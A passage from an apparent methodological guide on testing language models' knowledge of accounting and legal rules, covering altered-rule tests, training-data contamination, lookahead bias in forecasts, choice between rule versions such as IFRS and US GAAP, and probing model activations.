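Sadowski and Chudziak's data contain further evidence against simple recall of SARA's answers. The researchers removed a fact needed for the calculation, such as Alice's income, from some cases. A model that had memorised the case and its answer might still have given the original amount, but the four accurate models did so less than 2 percent of the time. However, these models had an explicit option to decline, which would have made a remembered answer easier to withhold.

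### What failure under an altered rule means

Suppose a model records the van correctly under the usual convention but gets it wrong when debits and credits are swapped. It may never have learned a general rule. But it may also have misread the instruction, or have seen the usual rule so often in training that it reverts to it. A qualified accountant would probably make some mistakes on the swapped version too. So failing the swapped version doesn't by itself show that the model lacks a general rule.

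The simplest control for separating these explanations is to state the *usual* rule in the same format and at the same length as the altered one. If the model fails there too, the format is the problem. Blair-Stanek and colleagues ran a similar check by rewriting their invented statutes as plain numbered sentences. GPT-3 answered 6,537 of 9,000 questions correctly in statute form and 6,562 in sentence form, so the legal layout did not cause its errors.

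Adding worked examples to the prompt is another control. Two solved questions raised GPT-3's score on the simplest invented statutes from 78 to 100 percent, so it evidently could apply such definitions. Its mistakes without the examples may have come largely from a tendency to say that provisions apply. Of 2,272 wrong answers on statutes and sentences with made-up words, 2,204 claimed that a provision applied when it didn't. Examples helped less with the most complicated statutes, where accuracy rose only from 75 to 81 percent, so the model still had some real difficulty with those.

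A tester can also ask the model about the altered rule in a separate question, such as "In this exercise, which side does an increase in an asset go on?" *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) does this with real legal changes, using a multiple-choice question about whether the old or the new law governs a case. If the model states the altered rule correctly and then makes the usual entry, it has understood the instruction but not applied it.

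Another way to test for habit is to ask the model to check an entry against the rule instead of writing one. Sadowski and Chudziak inserted contradictions into tax cases, for example by adding that Alice and Bob file jointly to a case where they file separately. When asked for the tax, the four accurate models ignored the conflict and returned the original answer 63 to 76 percent of the time. When asked whether the facts were consistent, the same models flagged 75 to 83 percent of the contradictions.

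If a test has more than two possible answers, a wrong answer can reveal which mistake the model made. For example, a test might take a 20 percent tax on income above 10,000 and raise the threshold to 12,000. The tax on an income of 30,000 is then 3,600. A model that answers 4,000 has used the old threshold, and one that answers 6,000 has ignored the threshold. Swapping debits and credits doesn't distinguish between mistakes, because reverting to habit, misreading the rule and guessing wrong all produce the same entry.

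Finally, the tester can state the same altered rule in made-up words. If a model handles swapped "zibs" and "zabs" but fails on swapped debits and credits, it is probably following the usual rule it learned with those familiar words. If it fails on both, it has trouble with the instruction or the reasoning.

Zimmerman and colleagues applied this principle in 2026 by describing invented languages to models. One language marks the past tense with *-qw*, the present with *-jx* and the future with *-kz*. The model has to translate from it into another language, where *-jx* is past, *-kz* is present and *-qw* is future. Copying the endings always gives the wrong tense, much as copying the usual entry fails when debits and credits swap. All five set-ups in the study got closer to the correct translation than random strings did, and a version of Qwen with reasoning turned on sometimes matched it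 exactly.

The researchers also checked whether models produced rare letter pairs simply because the prompt contained them. They showed models a list of these pairs and asked either for an ordinary English story or for a story in a language built from them. In GPT-4o's typical English story, the listed pairs made up 0.2 percent of all letter pairs, compared with 57 percent in the invented language. Llama, the only model without instruction tuning, showed no reliable difference between the two conditions.

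Scores fell sharply when the output had to consist mainly of digits and punctuation. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with reasoning had a typical score of 0.65 on this task, and GPT-4o, which had done fairly well on the tense-swapping task, had 0.06. A test that alters an accounting rule should therefore keep the usual layout and account names, because otherwise a low score may be due to unfamiliar symbols rather than the altered rule.

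Because an altered-rule test puts the rule in the prompt, evidence about stored rules has to come from unfamiliar transactions with no rule stated.

### Checking whether the model has met the test before

All these designs assume that the model has not seen the new case in training. Testers mainly check for contamination by searching the training text, writing questions about events after the training cutoff, or estimating from a model's behaviour whether it has seen a text.

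Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one, which appeared one to four times in the corpora that had it, in unrelated contexts. They also took 12 versions of their translation prompts and checked which token most often followed the same words in those corpora. The most common next token was part of the correct answer for only one version, and it was in the wrong position.

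A search like this can rule out exact copies in the corpora it covers, but not a paraphrase, a translation, or the same puzzle with other symbols. It also can't rule out copies elsewhere, and GPT-4o's training data is not public. The researchers accept that they haven't proved the models never saw the tasks in training. They rely more on how unusual the tasks are and how many different rules the models followed.

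Accounting exercises are even more likely to have new wording but a familiar pattern. A search for "Northgate Ltd buys a van for 23,750" may find nothing, even though thousands of pages contain the same exercise with another company and another price.

Questions written after the training cutoff have a similar weakness. They work well for events, because a model can't have memorised a share price that didn't exist yet. But a new exercise about a 500-year-old convention may differ from older exercises only in its date. The period after the cutoff is also short for recent models, and developers may train a model further on newer text.

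Membership tests are meant to infer, from the model itself, whether it saw a text in training. Many of them score how predictable a passage is to the model, because text from its training data should be unusually predictable. *MemGuard-Alpha* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tested five such methods on 42,800 prompts about large American companies, using seven models with up to 7 billion weights. For a fixed date, it checked whether the scores could be used to identify which models had that date in their training period.

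The raw scores reflected which model was being tested rather than what it remembered. The measure was the chance that a randomly chosen model with the date in its training period scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. It reached 0.99 with the raw scores, but fell to between 0.487 and 0.537 after an adjustment for the fact that some models give higher scores to everything.

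Roy and colleagues reported in an earlier version of their paper that filtering out suspect forecasts improved trading results by 49 percent. They withdrew that claim after correcting errors, including charging trading costs only to the rival strategies. Dropping the weakest model worked better than any of their filters. Membership tests might do better on larger models, which memorise more, but a tester shouldn't rely on a membership test without adjusting for differences between models.

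Kordjamshidi and colleagues used a quiz instead. A model had to pick the original SARA text from a list that also contained close rewrites and "none of the above". Because models tend to favour certain positions, the researchers first measured how often each model chose a position when none of the options was original. They then corrected the score:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here *p_o* is how often the model picks the original, and *p_e* is how often it would pick that position anyway. If a model picks the original 70 percent of the time in a position it otherwise chooses 10 percent of the time, κ is (0.7 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or about 0.67. The lowest estimates ranged from 24.5 percent for GPT-4o to 90.5 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

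Models that scored high on the quiz also tended to do well on the original SARA. But an AI system wrote the alternatives by swapping words, and a capable model might be able to tell which version the others were based on. Greater ability would then raise both scores. The quiz results give good reason to suspect memorisation, but the percentages don't measure how much of SARA a model has memorised.

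### When memory of company results looks like analysis

Suppose an analyst gives a model a company's 2019 accounts and asks it to forecast earnings for 2020. If the training text includes the 2020 results, the model can produce an impressive forecast, with plausible reasons, without analysing the accounts. The analyst may then trust its forecast for a year whose results nobody knows yet, and lose money if that forecast is wrong.

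Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, describe the contamination with a simple model. An outcome is the sum of what the available information predicts, *m*, and a surprise, *e*. A contaminated forecast contains part of the surprise:

forecast = m + γ × L × e

*L* measures how strongly the model has memorised the outcome, from 0 to 1, and γ measures how much that memory affects its forecast. The forecast's error shrinks to (1 − γL) times the surprise. If γL is 0.5, the average squared error is a quarter of what it would be without any memory of the outcome, so the model looks far more skilful than it is.

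To estimate *L*, the researchers give the model only a company's name, its stock-market ticker and a date, and ask whether the share price went up or down that day or whether the answer is unknown. They add the probabilities that the model gives to "up" and "down". A total near 1 means that the model gives almost no probability to "unknown" despite having nothing to analyse, so its answer must come from training. For example, Kodak announced a government loan to make ingredients for Covid-19 drugs on 28 July 2020, and its shares rose by as much as 318 percent the next day. Given only Kodak's name and the date of that rise, Llama 3.3 70B put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up".

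The second step checks whether memory affects the forecasts. Llama read 91,357 news headlines from 2012 to 2023 and rated each as good, neutral or bad for the share price, scored 1, 0 or −1. The researchers then fitted the next day's return to the rating, the recall score, and the product of the two:

return = a × rating + b × recall + c × (rating × recall) + other terms

If memory plays no part, *c* should be zero, but it was 0.162, and *a* was 0.141. A rating one step higher was therefore associated with a return 0.141 percentage points higher when the model recalled nothing, and 0.303 points higher when it had full confidence in its recall. The direction the model recalled without seeing a headline also predicted returns, but only in the half of cases with higher recall scores.

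A positive *c* could also have another cause. Days that a model remembers well are often days of dramatic news, when a good or bad headline would go with a larger price movement even if the forecaster had no memory of the outcome. Gao and colleagues checked this with data from after Llama's December 2023 cutoff. None of the 7,806 recall questions about 2024 had a score above 0.0001, and *c* was no longer statistically significant. However, with recall scores all practically zero, the data could hardly have produced a reliable *c* whichever explanation was right. The ratings still predicted returns in 2024, so Llama was also getting useful information from the headlines.

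The researchers repeated the test with forecasts of companies' investment spending, based on transcripts of calls in which managers discuss results. Memory was much rarer here, with only 2.1 percent of recall scores before the cutoff above 0.5. The estimate of *c* was positive but only just significant. A tester could adapt the question to earnings forecasts by asking whether a company's profit rose in a given quarter, with no accounts in the prompt.

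Hiding a company's name does not always stop a model from recognizing it, because other details can identify it. A well-read person could still recognize Kodak in a headline about a loan for Covid-19 drug ingredients, even if "Company A" replaced the name. A set of accounts contains even more clues, since an exact revenue figure may belong to only one company in one year. Removing those clues can also remove information that an honest analyst would need. Roy and colleagues cite evidence that losing this information can do more harm than letting the model rely on memory.

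Testers can test whether a model still recognises a disguised case. Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, gave GPT-4o economic figures without dates and had it judge their effect on currencies. When asked to guess the year of each figure, the model was right 5.6 percent of the time, compared with about 3.4 percent for random guessing among the 29 years. Izadyar also built a hypothetical portfolio from the model's recall of past currency returns and found that its results were unrelated to those of the forecasts. Both checks suggest that the forecasts didn't depend on memory, but a model may respond to a familiar figure without being able to name its year, just as models often recognise facts they can't recall.

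Another approach leaves the name in place and suppresses the memory. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, train one small model on the information to forget and another on information to keep. At each token, they adjust the large model's scores by the difference between the two small ones:

adjusted score = large model's score + α × (keep score − forget score)

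The method lowers the probability of tokens that the "forget" model favours. With it, Gemma 3 27B suggested far fewer of the takeovers it had memorised when asked which company a buyer should acquire. The method needs examples of what to forget, so it can miss memories that nobody suspected. It also becomes unstable when the small models use a different answer format from the large one.

A tester can also keep the company's name and change its accounts. If the tester replaces the real figures with ones that show falling orders and rising costs, a profit forecast based on them should fall. If the model still predicts the profit that the company later reported, it is probably remembering the result.

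## Testing which version of a convention the model applies

An exercise that swaps debits and credits uses a rule that no accountant follows, but real conventions also come in different versions, each correct for some companies in some years. If a machine recovers its value after a write-down, IFRS, the international standards, may require a company to record the recovery, while US GAAP, the American rules, prohibits recording it. Training text that covers both therefore contains opposite answers to what looks like one question.

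### Why one question can have two right answers

Writers often leave out the country and the year because their readers already know them, and their pages stay online after the rules change. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) checked the citations in 78,361 published answers to legal questions and found that 36 percent cite at least one law that is no longer in force. In most of these answers, the law was in force at the time of writing, so nothing on the page indicates to a model that it has since expired. For example, an answer from January 2025 about a husband's leave after a caesarean birth correctly quotes a law that was replaced six months later.

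If a question names no country, the model may assume one. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, gave seven models 60 short topics, such as legal protections against discrimination, in English and in Chinese. When told to give a single answer, the models assumed American rules in 74.5 percent of responses to English prompts and Chinese rules in 53.3 percent of responses to Chinese prompts. Without that instruction, they often answered English prompts in general terms or compared countries. A British and an American bookkeeper might ask the same question about a lease, so a test that requires one answer partly measures which country the model assumes.

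Models also miss ambiguities that are specific to accounting. In *FinInteract* (2026), the question "What were General Electric's revenues?" could refer to the total of $67.95 billion, or to the $26.79 billion recognised at a single point in time rather than over a period. Models gave one figure without asking which was meant. They almost always noticed when a question was unclear about the company unit, the measure or the period, but never when the recognition policy was unclear. The total is a sensible default here, but a default can be badly wrong when two frameworks disagree.

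A test question should specify the accounting framework, the date, and the company. The framework isn't always IFRS or US GAAP. *FinStat2SQL* (2025) notes that Vietnam, for example, has national standards that differ from IFRS. The type of company matters because American private companies had three more years than public ones to adopt the current lease standard. Even a one-year error in the date can matter. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) found that using the previous year's American tax law changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half of the returns tested. Answers can also depend on a company's own practices, such as which account it uses for software subscriptions.

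### Four contrasts with exact answers

The best test cases have a different numerical answer under each version. Suppose a company buys a machine for 100,000 and depreciates it evenly over ten years. After two years, the machine's book value is 80,000, and the company records an impairment loss that reduces it to 48,000. Two more years of depreciation bring it down to 36,000. The market then improves, and the machine's recoverable amount, the most the company could get by using or selling it, rises to 70,000.

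According to the accounting firm PwC, US GAAP prohibits reversing such a loss, while IFRS permits it under certain criteria for assets other than goodwill. IAS 36, the international standard on impairment, requires the reversal if the estimates behind the recoverable amount have improved. It also limits the machine's new book value to what it would have been without the loss, which is 60,000. The correct answer is therefore 36,000 under US GAAP and 60,000 under IFRS. A model that answers 70,000 has applied the IFRS reversal but missed the limit.

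The question should state that the company has already recorded the first loss, because the two frameworks use different tests for recording a loss. It should also state that the company still uses the machine, because US GAAP has separate rules for assets that a company plans to sell. PwC describes a similar contrast for the capitalised costs of winning or fulfilling a contract, which testers can use as a less familiar case.

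Leases need two numbers. A tenant signs a three-year office lease and pays 10,000 at the end of each year. At 5 percent interest, the payments have a present value of

10,000 / 1.05 + 10,000 / 1.05² + 10,000 / 1.05³ ≈ 27,232

| Lease standard | Asset at the start | Cost in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| IAS 17 (IFRS) or ASC 840 (US GAAP), the older standards | 0 | 10,000 |
| IFRS 16 | 27,232 | 10,439 |
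| ASC 842, the current American standard | 27,232 | 10,000 |

Under the older standards, a lease like this stayed off the balance sheet. IFRS 16 and ASC 842 both record it there as an asset with a matching liability. Under IFRS 16, the tenant then records depreciation of 9,077 and interest of 1,362 in the first year, while ASC 842 keeps the annual cost level for ordinary office leases. A test for ASC 842 therefore needs to check both the asset and the annual cost, because the older standards give the same cost and IFRS 16 also records an asset.

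A question about crypto assets can test which of two versions of US GAAP a model applies. Suppose a software company buys bitcoin for 60,000, and the price falls to 40,000 before rising to 75,000 by the end of the year. Under the old rules, the company had to write the bitcoin down to 40,000 and could not write it up again. ASU 2023-08, a 2023 update to US GAAP, requires the company to use the current market value, so the balance sheet shows 75,000 and the company reports a gain of 15,000. The update applies to financial years beginning after 15 December 2024, but companies could adopt it early, so a question about 2024 has to state whether this company did.

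The fourth contrast is in how companies lay out their accounts. IFRS 18 replaces IAS 1 for financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2027, and companies can apply it earlier, according to the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*. IFRS 18 sorts income and expenses into five categories and requires subtotals such as operating profit, as Grant Thornton's *IFRS 18 compliance* explains. IAS 1 does not require an operating profit line. The answer to "Must the company show operating profit?" is therefore no for 2026 and yes for 2027, unless the company applies IFRS 18 early.

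Even a question that states the year may not determine which standard applies. According to Mondaq's *Preparing for the new IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements*, the 2027 accounts must also present the 2026 figures under IFRS 18, so the 2026 figures will have two correct layouts, one in each year's accounts. IFRS 18 also keeps some paragraphs of IAS 1, and questions about those paragraphs can't show which standard the model applied.

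### A large test on Chinese court cases

The closest large test of this problem comes from Chinese civil law. China's Civil Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced separate laws on contracts, property, marriage and other subjects. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, so a judge in 2023 may have to apply the old Contract Law to a dispute about a 2016 agreement. There are exceptions, such as when the old law had no rule on the point.

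*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* draws on 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half citing the older laws and half citing the Code. The researchers gave models the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and asked which articles applied. They scored each answer against the court's citations:

score = articles named in the right version / all articles named by the model or the court

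If the court cites two articles of the old Contract Law, and the model names one correctly but gives the Code's version of the other, the score is 1/2. If the model also names an irrelevant article, the score falls to 1/3. The percentages below are averages of this score, not the share of cases a model got completely right. The researchers tested nine models on four random samples of 100 cases from each half, with reasoning turned on.

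All nine models scored above 70 percent on new-law cases and below 25 percent on old-law cases. GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap, with scores of 70 and 24 percent. Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of errors came from using the Code where an older law applied, and at most 14 percent came from the reverse mistake. Random confusion between versions would have produced a more even split.

The researchers then tested the underlying knowledge separately. In 50 questions, they showed the models the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or its predecessor. The models got 88 to 100 percent right. In another 16 questions, they described a situation in general terms, such as a contract from before 2021 that was still being performed afterwards, and asked which law governed. Every model scored above 80 percent on these.

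More reasoning often did not help the models use this knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1 and 3 percent on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, scored 29 percent, while the reasoning version scored 2 percent.

The models did much better with a short reminder to pay attention to the timing of events and to whether laws apply retroactively. This reminder did not state any legal rule, but a longer version also explained the main rule and its exceptions. The table shows five of the models, all with reasoning turned on.

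| Model | New-law cases | Old-law cases | Old-law, short reminder | Old-law, rules explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% | 1% | 11% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75% | 9% | 39% | 44% |
| GLM-4.7 | 79% | 8% | 34% | 44% |
| Qwen3-80B | 80% | 3% | 39% | 51% |
| Qwen3-235B | 73% | 15% | 33% | 32% |

### Holding a rule and applying it

The short reminder contained no law, so the models must already have had much of the knowledge they needed to improve. They evidently didn't use it unless something in the prompt drew attention to dates. The reminder did little for most models with reasoning turned off, which suggests that applying the right version takes several steps. In four models that the researchers ran themselves, the reminders also made next-token predictions less certain where the reasoning mentioned laws or their dates. This is consistent with the models reconsidering their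 first choice, but doesn't prove that they did.

The test may exaggerate the gap between knowing and applying. The knowledge questions tested recognition, and those on the source of a provision offered only two options, while the cases required models to recall article numbers. A model might recognise the old Contract Law without remembering its article numbers, which may be one reason even the reminded models scored far lower on old-law cases than on new-law ones.

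The researchers tested the reminders only on old-law cases. A reminder that made a model choose older law more often, regardless of which law applied, would also have raised these scores, but it would have made new-law answers worse. Results for newer models show that this trade-off can occur. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol from none to low, its score rose from 12 to 41 percent on old-law cases and fell from 79 to 69 percent on new-law cases. The gain was larger than the loss, so the model did get better at telling the cases apart, but part of the old-law gain may have come from a general shift toward choosing older law.

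The answer key comes from the courts' citations. Two legally trained co-authors reviewed about 1 percent of the judgments to check that the software had extracted the text correctly, but this doesn't show that each judge chose the right law. The Code also preserves much of the older laws' content, so a model that cites the wrong version may still describe the right rule. A wrong citation would matter in court but may not change who wins.

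All the cases come from one legal system and one reform, and the nine main models are no longer current. The researchers also tested the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families, without reminders. Every version still did better on new-law cases than on old-law ones, and the best old-law score was 41 percent. Newer models have since replaced these too, so the gap may now be smaller.

Models don't always prefer the newer rule. In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three chatbots on Indian contract law, including ten cases about a 2018 amendment that made courts more likely to order people to carry out their contracts. The chatbots got 50 to 70 percent of those ten cases right, compared with 80 to 100 percent on two groups of cases about settled rules. The errors often came from applying the older rule. Each answer moves the ten-case score by ten percentage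 points, though, and the amendment's effect on existing contracts was legally unsettled. John and colleagues suggest that the many judgments under the older rule outweigh the newer text. If they are right, whether a model prefers the older or newer version will vary from one convention to another, and a tester shouldn't assume either in advance.

### When the right document is in the prompt

A model that has the relevant document in its prompt still has to choose the right version. Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Present and Time Past*, wrote 3,050 questions about 644 Bangladeshi customs documents issued between 1969 and 2025. Of the nine models' pooled answers, about 34 percent were right without any documents. Another 37 percent became right when the models received the relevant documents, and 29 percent were still wrong.

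One test question was about the main legal basis for making customs rules as of 29 May 2024. The expected answer was the Customs Act of 2023. DeepSeek answered with the 1969 Act, which the 2023 Act had replaced, both with and without the relevant document in its prompt. This is a single case, and the cause is uncertain. When given the document, the model linked the 1969 Act to a 2023 audit manual, so it may have misread the text rather than relied on memory.

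Another part of the study placed a false statement about a rule's version in the prompt. The models adopted the false version 65 percent of the time when they had no other document, but only 16 percent of the time when they also had the correct text. Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow a confident answer from memory over the supplied text. These figures support the milder conclusion that the correct document usually, but not always, prevents the error.

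Without documents, models may also guess a rule's history from a surface pattern, such as amounts rising over time. The duty-free allowance for airline crew in Bangladesh rose from 100 to 300 dollars and later fell to 150. When asked to put the three amounts in chronological order from memory, all nine models answered 100, 150, 300. When given the documents, eight of the nine got the order right. A test of tax thresholds should therefore include a year in which the threshold fell.

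A model can reach the correct final answer while using the wrong version of a rule. *NitiBench+* (2026) tested 13 models on Thai law and replaced today's legal text with the text in force at the time of each case. For repealed rules, this raised the average combined score for verdict and reasoning by 0.79 points, compared with 0.01 for rules that had not changed. Agreement with the court's verdict rose by only 4.5 percentage points, so a tester who marked only the verdicts would have missed most of the difference. Similarly, a tester who asked only for the annual lease cost could not tell whether a model had applied ASC 842 or the older standards.

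### Transitional provisions

Some rules still apply to certain cases after a newer rule takes effect. Legal theorists call a rule *in force* if it belongs to the current law and *applicable* if officials must use it for a particular case. Transitional provisions often keep an old treatment applicable for a fixed period after it is no longer in force.

On 1 January 2015, South Korea introduced a new test for whether a company counts as small or medium-sized. A transitional provision let companies that qualified under the old test keep their status until 31 March 2018. Someone who read only the main text would wrongly conclude that many of these companies lost their status in 2015. Bae wrote the rules as a program and compared its results with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies gave their own status. Including the transitional provision raised agreement from 83–86 percent to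 89–90 percent.

The comparison also tested Bae's interpretation of the law. Lawyers can read the provision in two ways, which give different results for 189 of the annual statements. Of these, 130 matched Bae's reading and the rest matched the other. An answer key written by one expert may therefore contain that expert's mistakes, so anyone testing a model on accounting rules should compare the key with what companies reported.

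A test question about a company's move to IFRS 16 has to state which of two options the company chose. When companies adopted the standard in 2019, they could either recalculate their 2018 figures under it or leave those figures alone and adjust their opening balances. Two companies with identical leases could therefore publish 2019 accounts in which one showed lease assets for 2018 and the other showed none, and both would be right.

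A test could also cover changes other than replacement. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) uses seven relations between legal texts, including corrections, extensions, and new rules that displace old ones without openly repealing them. Accounting rules are extended too. In 2020, the international standard-setter gave tenants a simpler treatment for Covid-related rent reductions on payments due by June 2021, and it later extended the deadline to June 2022. A model could remember the treatment but still apply the original deadline.

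### Telling ignorance, confusion and preference apart

Suppose a tester asks a model about a British listed company's office lease in 2017, and the model puts an asset of 27,232 on the balance sheet. The older standard, IAS 17, applied that year, so the right figure is zero. The model may not have learned the older standard, may have mixed up the two standards, or may have learned both and applied the newer one by default. The tester can distinguish these explanations by asking three kinds of question in separate conversations, with search turned off.

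The tester asks three kinds of question. The first names the standard, as in "Under IAS 17, what asset does the tenant record?" The second asks which standard governs a British listed company's accounts for 2017. The third describes the full case, including the company and the year, but doesn't name a standard. The tester also asks all three kinds about cases under the newer standard, IFRS 16.

| Explanation | Standard named | Which standard governs? | Full case |
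|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the older rule | Wrong for IAS 17, right for IFRS 16 | Right or wrong | Wrong for 2017 |
| Confusion of versions | Some errors in both directions | Some errors in both directions | Errors in both directions |
| Default preference for the newer rule | Right for both | Right for both | Wrong for 2017, right for 2020 |

A model that has not learned IAS 17 and one that favors IFRS 16 can make the same errors on full cases, so the tester needs the other two columns to tell them apart. The tester can also put the text of both standards in the prompt without indicating which applies. A model that only lacked knowledge of IAS 17 should then improve, while one that strongly favors IFRS 16 may still apply it. A fourth question, with no date or framework, shows which version the model assumes by default.

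Two numbers help to separate confusion from preference. Let *h* be how often the model gives the newer answer when the newer rule applies, and *f* how often it gives the newer answer when the older rule applies:

discrimination = h − f

preference for the newer rule = (h + f) / 2

Suppose a model applies the newer rule in 95 percent of new-rule cases (*h* = 0.95) and in 85 percent of old-rule cases (*f* = 0.85). It barely distinguishes the two kinds of case (*h* − *f* = 0.10) and strongly prefers the newer rule (the average of *h* and *f* is 0.90). A model with *h* = 0.55 and *f* = 0.45 distinguishes them equally badly but has no preference (the average is 0.50). If a reminder changes the first model's values to *h* = 0.60 and *f* = 0.50, its accuracy on old-rule cases rises from 15 to 50 percent, but its accuracy on new-rule cases falls from 95 to 60 percent, and *h* − *f* is still 0.10.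 The tester therefore has to try any reminder on both kinds of case.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) used two other controls in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, which tested whether models could spot citations of internet standards that newer ones had replaced. They asked about each replaced standard for dates before and after its replacement, so a model that rejected every old standard would get half of these questions wrong. They also included older standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced. In accounting, IAS 36 could serve as this second control, because the standard-setter has amended it several times and it is still in force.

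In Shah and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 citations of replaced standards when it had only the texts, but just one when it also had an incomplete record that wrongly listed those standards as in force. A tester who uses a model to mark answers should therefore give it the calculated answer for each version, such as 0 for IAS 17 and 27,232 for IFRS 16, rather than a list of current standards that may be out of date.

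## Looking for knowledge in the model's internal activity

The tests described so far judge a model by its answers. But when a model puts a lease on the wrong balance sheet, its internal activity may still encode which standard applied. Researchers look for this information with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal activity without changing the model's weights.

### Building a probe

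As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations per token. At the last token of "accounts payable", the activations depend on the account name and everything before it. A probe tests whether they also contain other information, such as the fact that accounts payable is a liability. Companies rarely publish the activations of commercial models, so outside researchers mostly probe open models.

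Mehri and Schütze used a typical procedure. To test whether a model's activations contain the continent of a place, they gave it the words "Paris is located in" and recorded the activations at "Paris". They did the same for many other places. A classifier with thousands of inputs and few examples can fit almost any labels, so they reduced each list of activations to its 16 main directions of variation. The probe takes this shorter list, *z*, and computes

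softmax(Wz + b)

*W* contains one row of weights for each continent, and *b* contains one constant for each. Softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities, as it does when the model predicts the next token. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to make the correct continents more likely, with a small penalty for large weights. The probe is linear because each score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If it works on places it wasn't trained on, the continent is linearly readable.

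Nobody knows in advance which layer to use, and choosing the one with the best test score would inflate the result. Mehri and Schütze therefore split the places into ten groups and tested the probe on each group in turn, using only the other nine to choose the layer. They measure linear readability as the probe's accuracy, with every continent counting equally, minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common continent.

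### What a high score can hide

A probe may learn the answers itself instead of finding them in the model. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech, which could memorise that "walk" is a verb.

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. Each word gets one random label and keeps it wherever the word appears, so a probe can do well only by memorising words. They define

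selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

Suppose one probe scores 97 percent on real labels and 92 percent on random ones, while a second scores 96 and 70 percent. The second is better evidence about the model because its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is 26 points instead of 5. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer them.

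This control has limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a simple lookup table can solve the random-label task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped when the probes were applied to a model with random weights, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe. If none of the test words appeared in the probe's training data, accuracy on random labels is at chance for any probe, which makes the control uninformative.

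A further control is to measure how well a simple program can predict the answer from the text alone. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls this score the floor and calculates how much of the remaining room a probe covers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg applied this to a well-known claim that Llama 2 represents the locations of places. The scores run from 0, for always guessing the average location, to 1, for perfect prediction. A program that only counted short letter sequences in place names scored 0.61 for places worldwide and 0.46 for places in the United States. The published probes closed 63 to 77 percent of the gap between those scores and 1, so the claim holds up. For places within New York City, the letter-counting program scored 0.33 and the published scores were 0.22 and 0.36, which gives no good evidence that the model has an internal map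 of the city. Account names would raise the same problem, because a program that looks for words like "payable" and "expense" can classify many accounts correctly.

Information in a model's activations may have no effect on its answers. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in one common kind of network, where an early layer can separate two groups perfectly and a later layer can multiply the difference by zero. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested whether a model used the information that probes could read by removing it and measuring the effect on the model's word predictions. It found that high probe accuracy did not mean that the model used the information.

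### Facts that support new learning

Mehri and Schütze wanted to know which of its known facts a model can build on when it learns something new. They took a relation that models already know, such as the continent of each place, and gave each answer an arbitrary label. Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra", so the new relation links Paris to "crab" through Europe.

They then fine-tuned models on sentences about an imaginary novel, such as "The emblem of Italy shows the crab". The sentences never mentioned continents or explained the labels. They held out some places, including Munich, so a model that gave "crab" as Munich's emblem must have used something it already knew about Munich. Each training fact appeared 80 times, in four wordings, and the test used a fifth wording. Every model learned its training facts perfectly, so failures on the held-out places can't be due to too little training.

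The experiment covered 70 relations, including the headquarters of companies and the population bands of towns, in eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. For each model, the researchers compared three scores across the relations: linear readability before fine-tuning, recall of the original facts, and accuracy on the held-out cases after fine-tuning. The table shows the lowest and highest correlations among the models.

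| Predictor of held-out accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Linear readability, controlling for recall | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Linear readability, with all four controls | 0.70 to 0.82 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 |
| Recall, controlling for linear readability | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The four controls were recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples, and how often the places, companies or people appear in a large public training text. A correlation of 0.90 means linear readability accounts for about 81 percent of the variation between relations. With all four controls, the average correlation was 0.77, so linear readability still accounts for about 59 percent of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. The researchers also replaced the animals with 13 other kinds of label in one model, which made almost no difference.

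The models' mistakes also matched the probe's highest-ranked answers more often than expected by chance. If a model gives "zebra" for Munich, for example, its mistake corresponds to Asia. The mistaken answer was among the probe's top three in 21.5 percent of such errors, compared with 8.8 percent when the researchers shuffled the errors. It was among the original model's top three in 11.5 percent, compared with 7.3 percent after shuffling.

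Mehri and Schütze call a fact *active* if it helps the model learn more than the fact itself, and *inert* if the model can recall it but can't build on it in a given task. This distinction matters to a firm that trains a model on its own accounting policies. The model might always correctly say that unearned revenue (money received before the work is done) is a liability. But if the firm teaches it a new treatment using other liabilities as examples, the model may not apply that treatment to unearned revenue.

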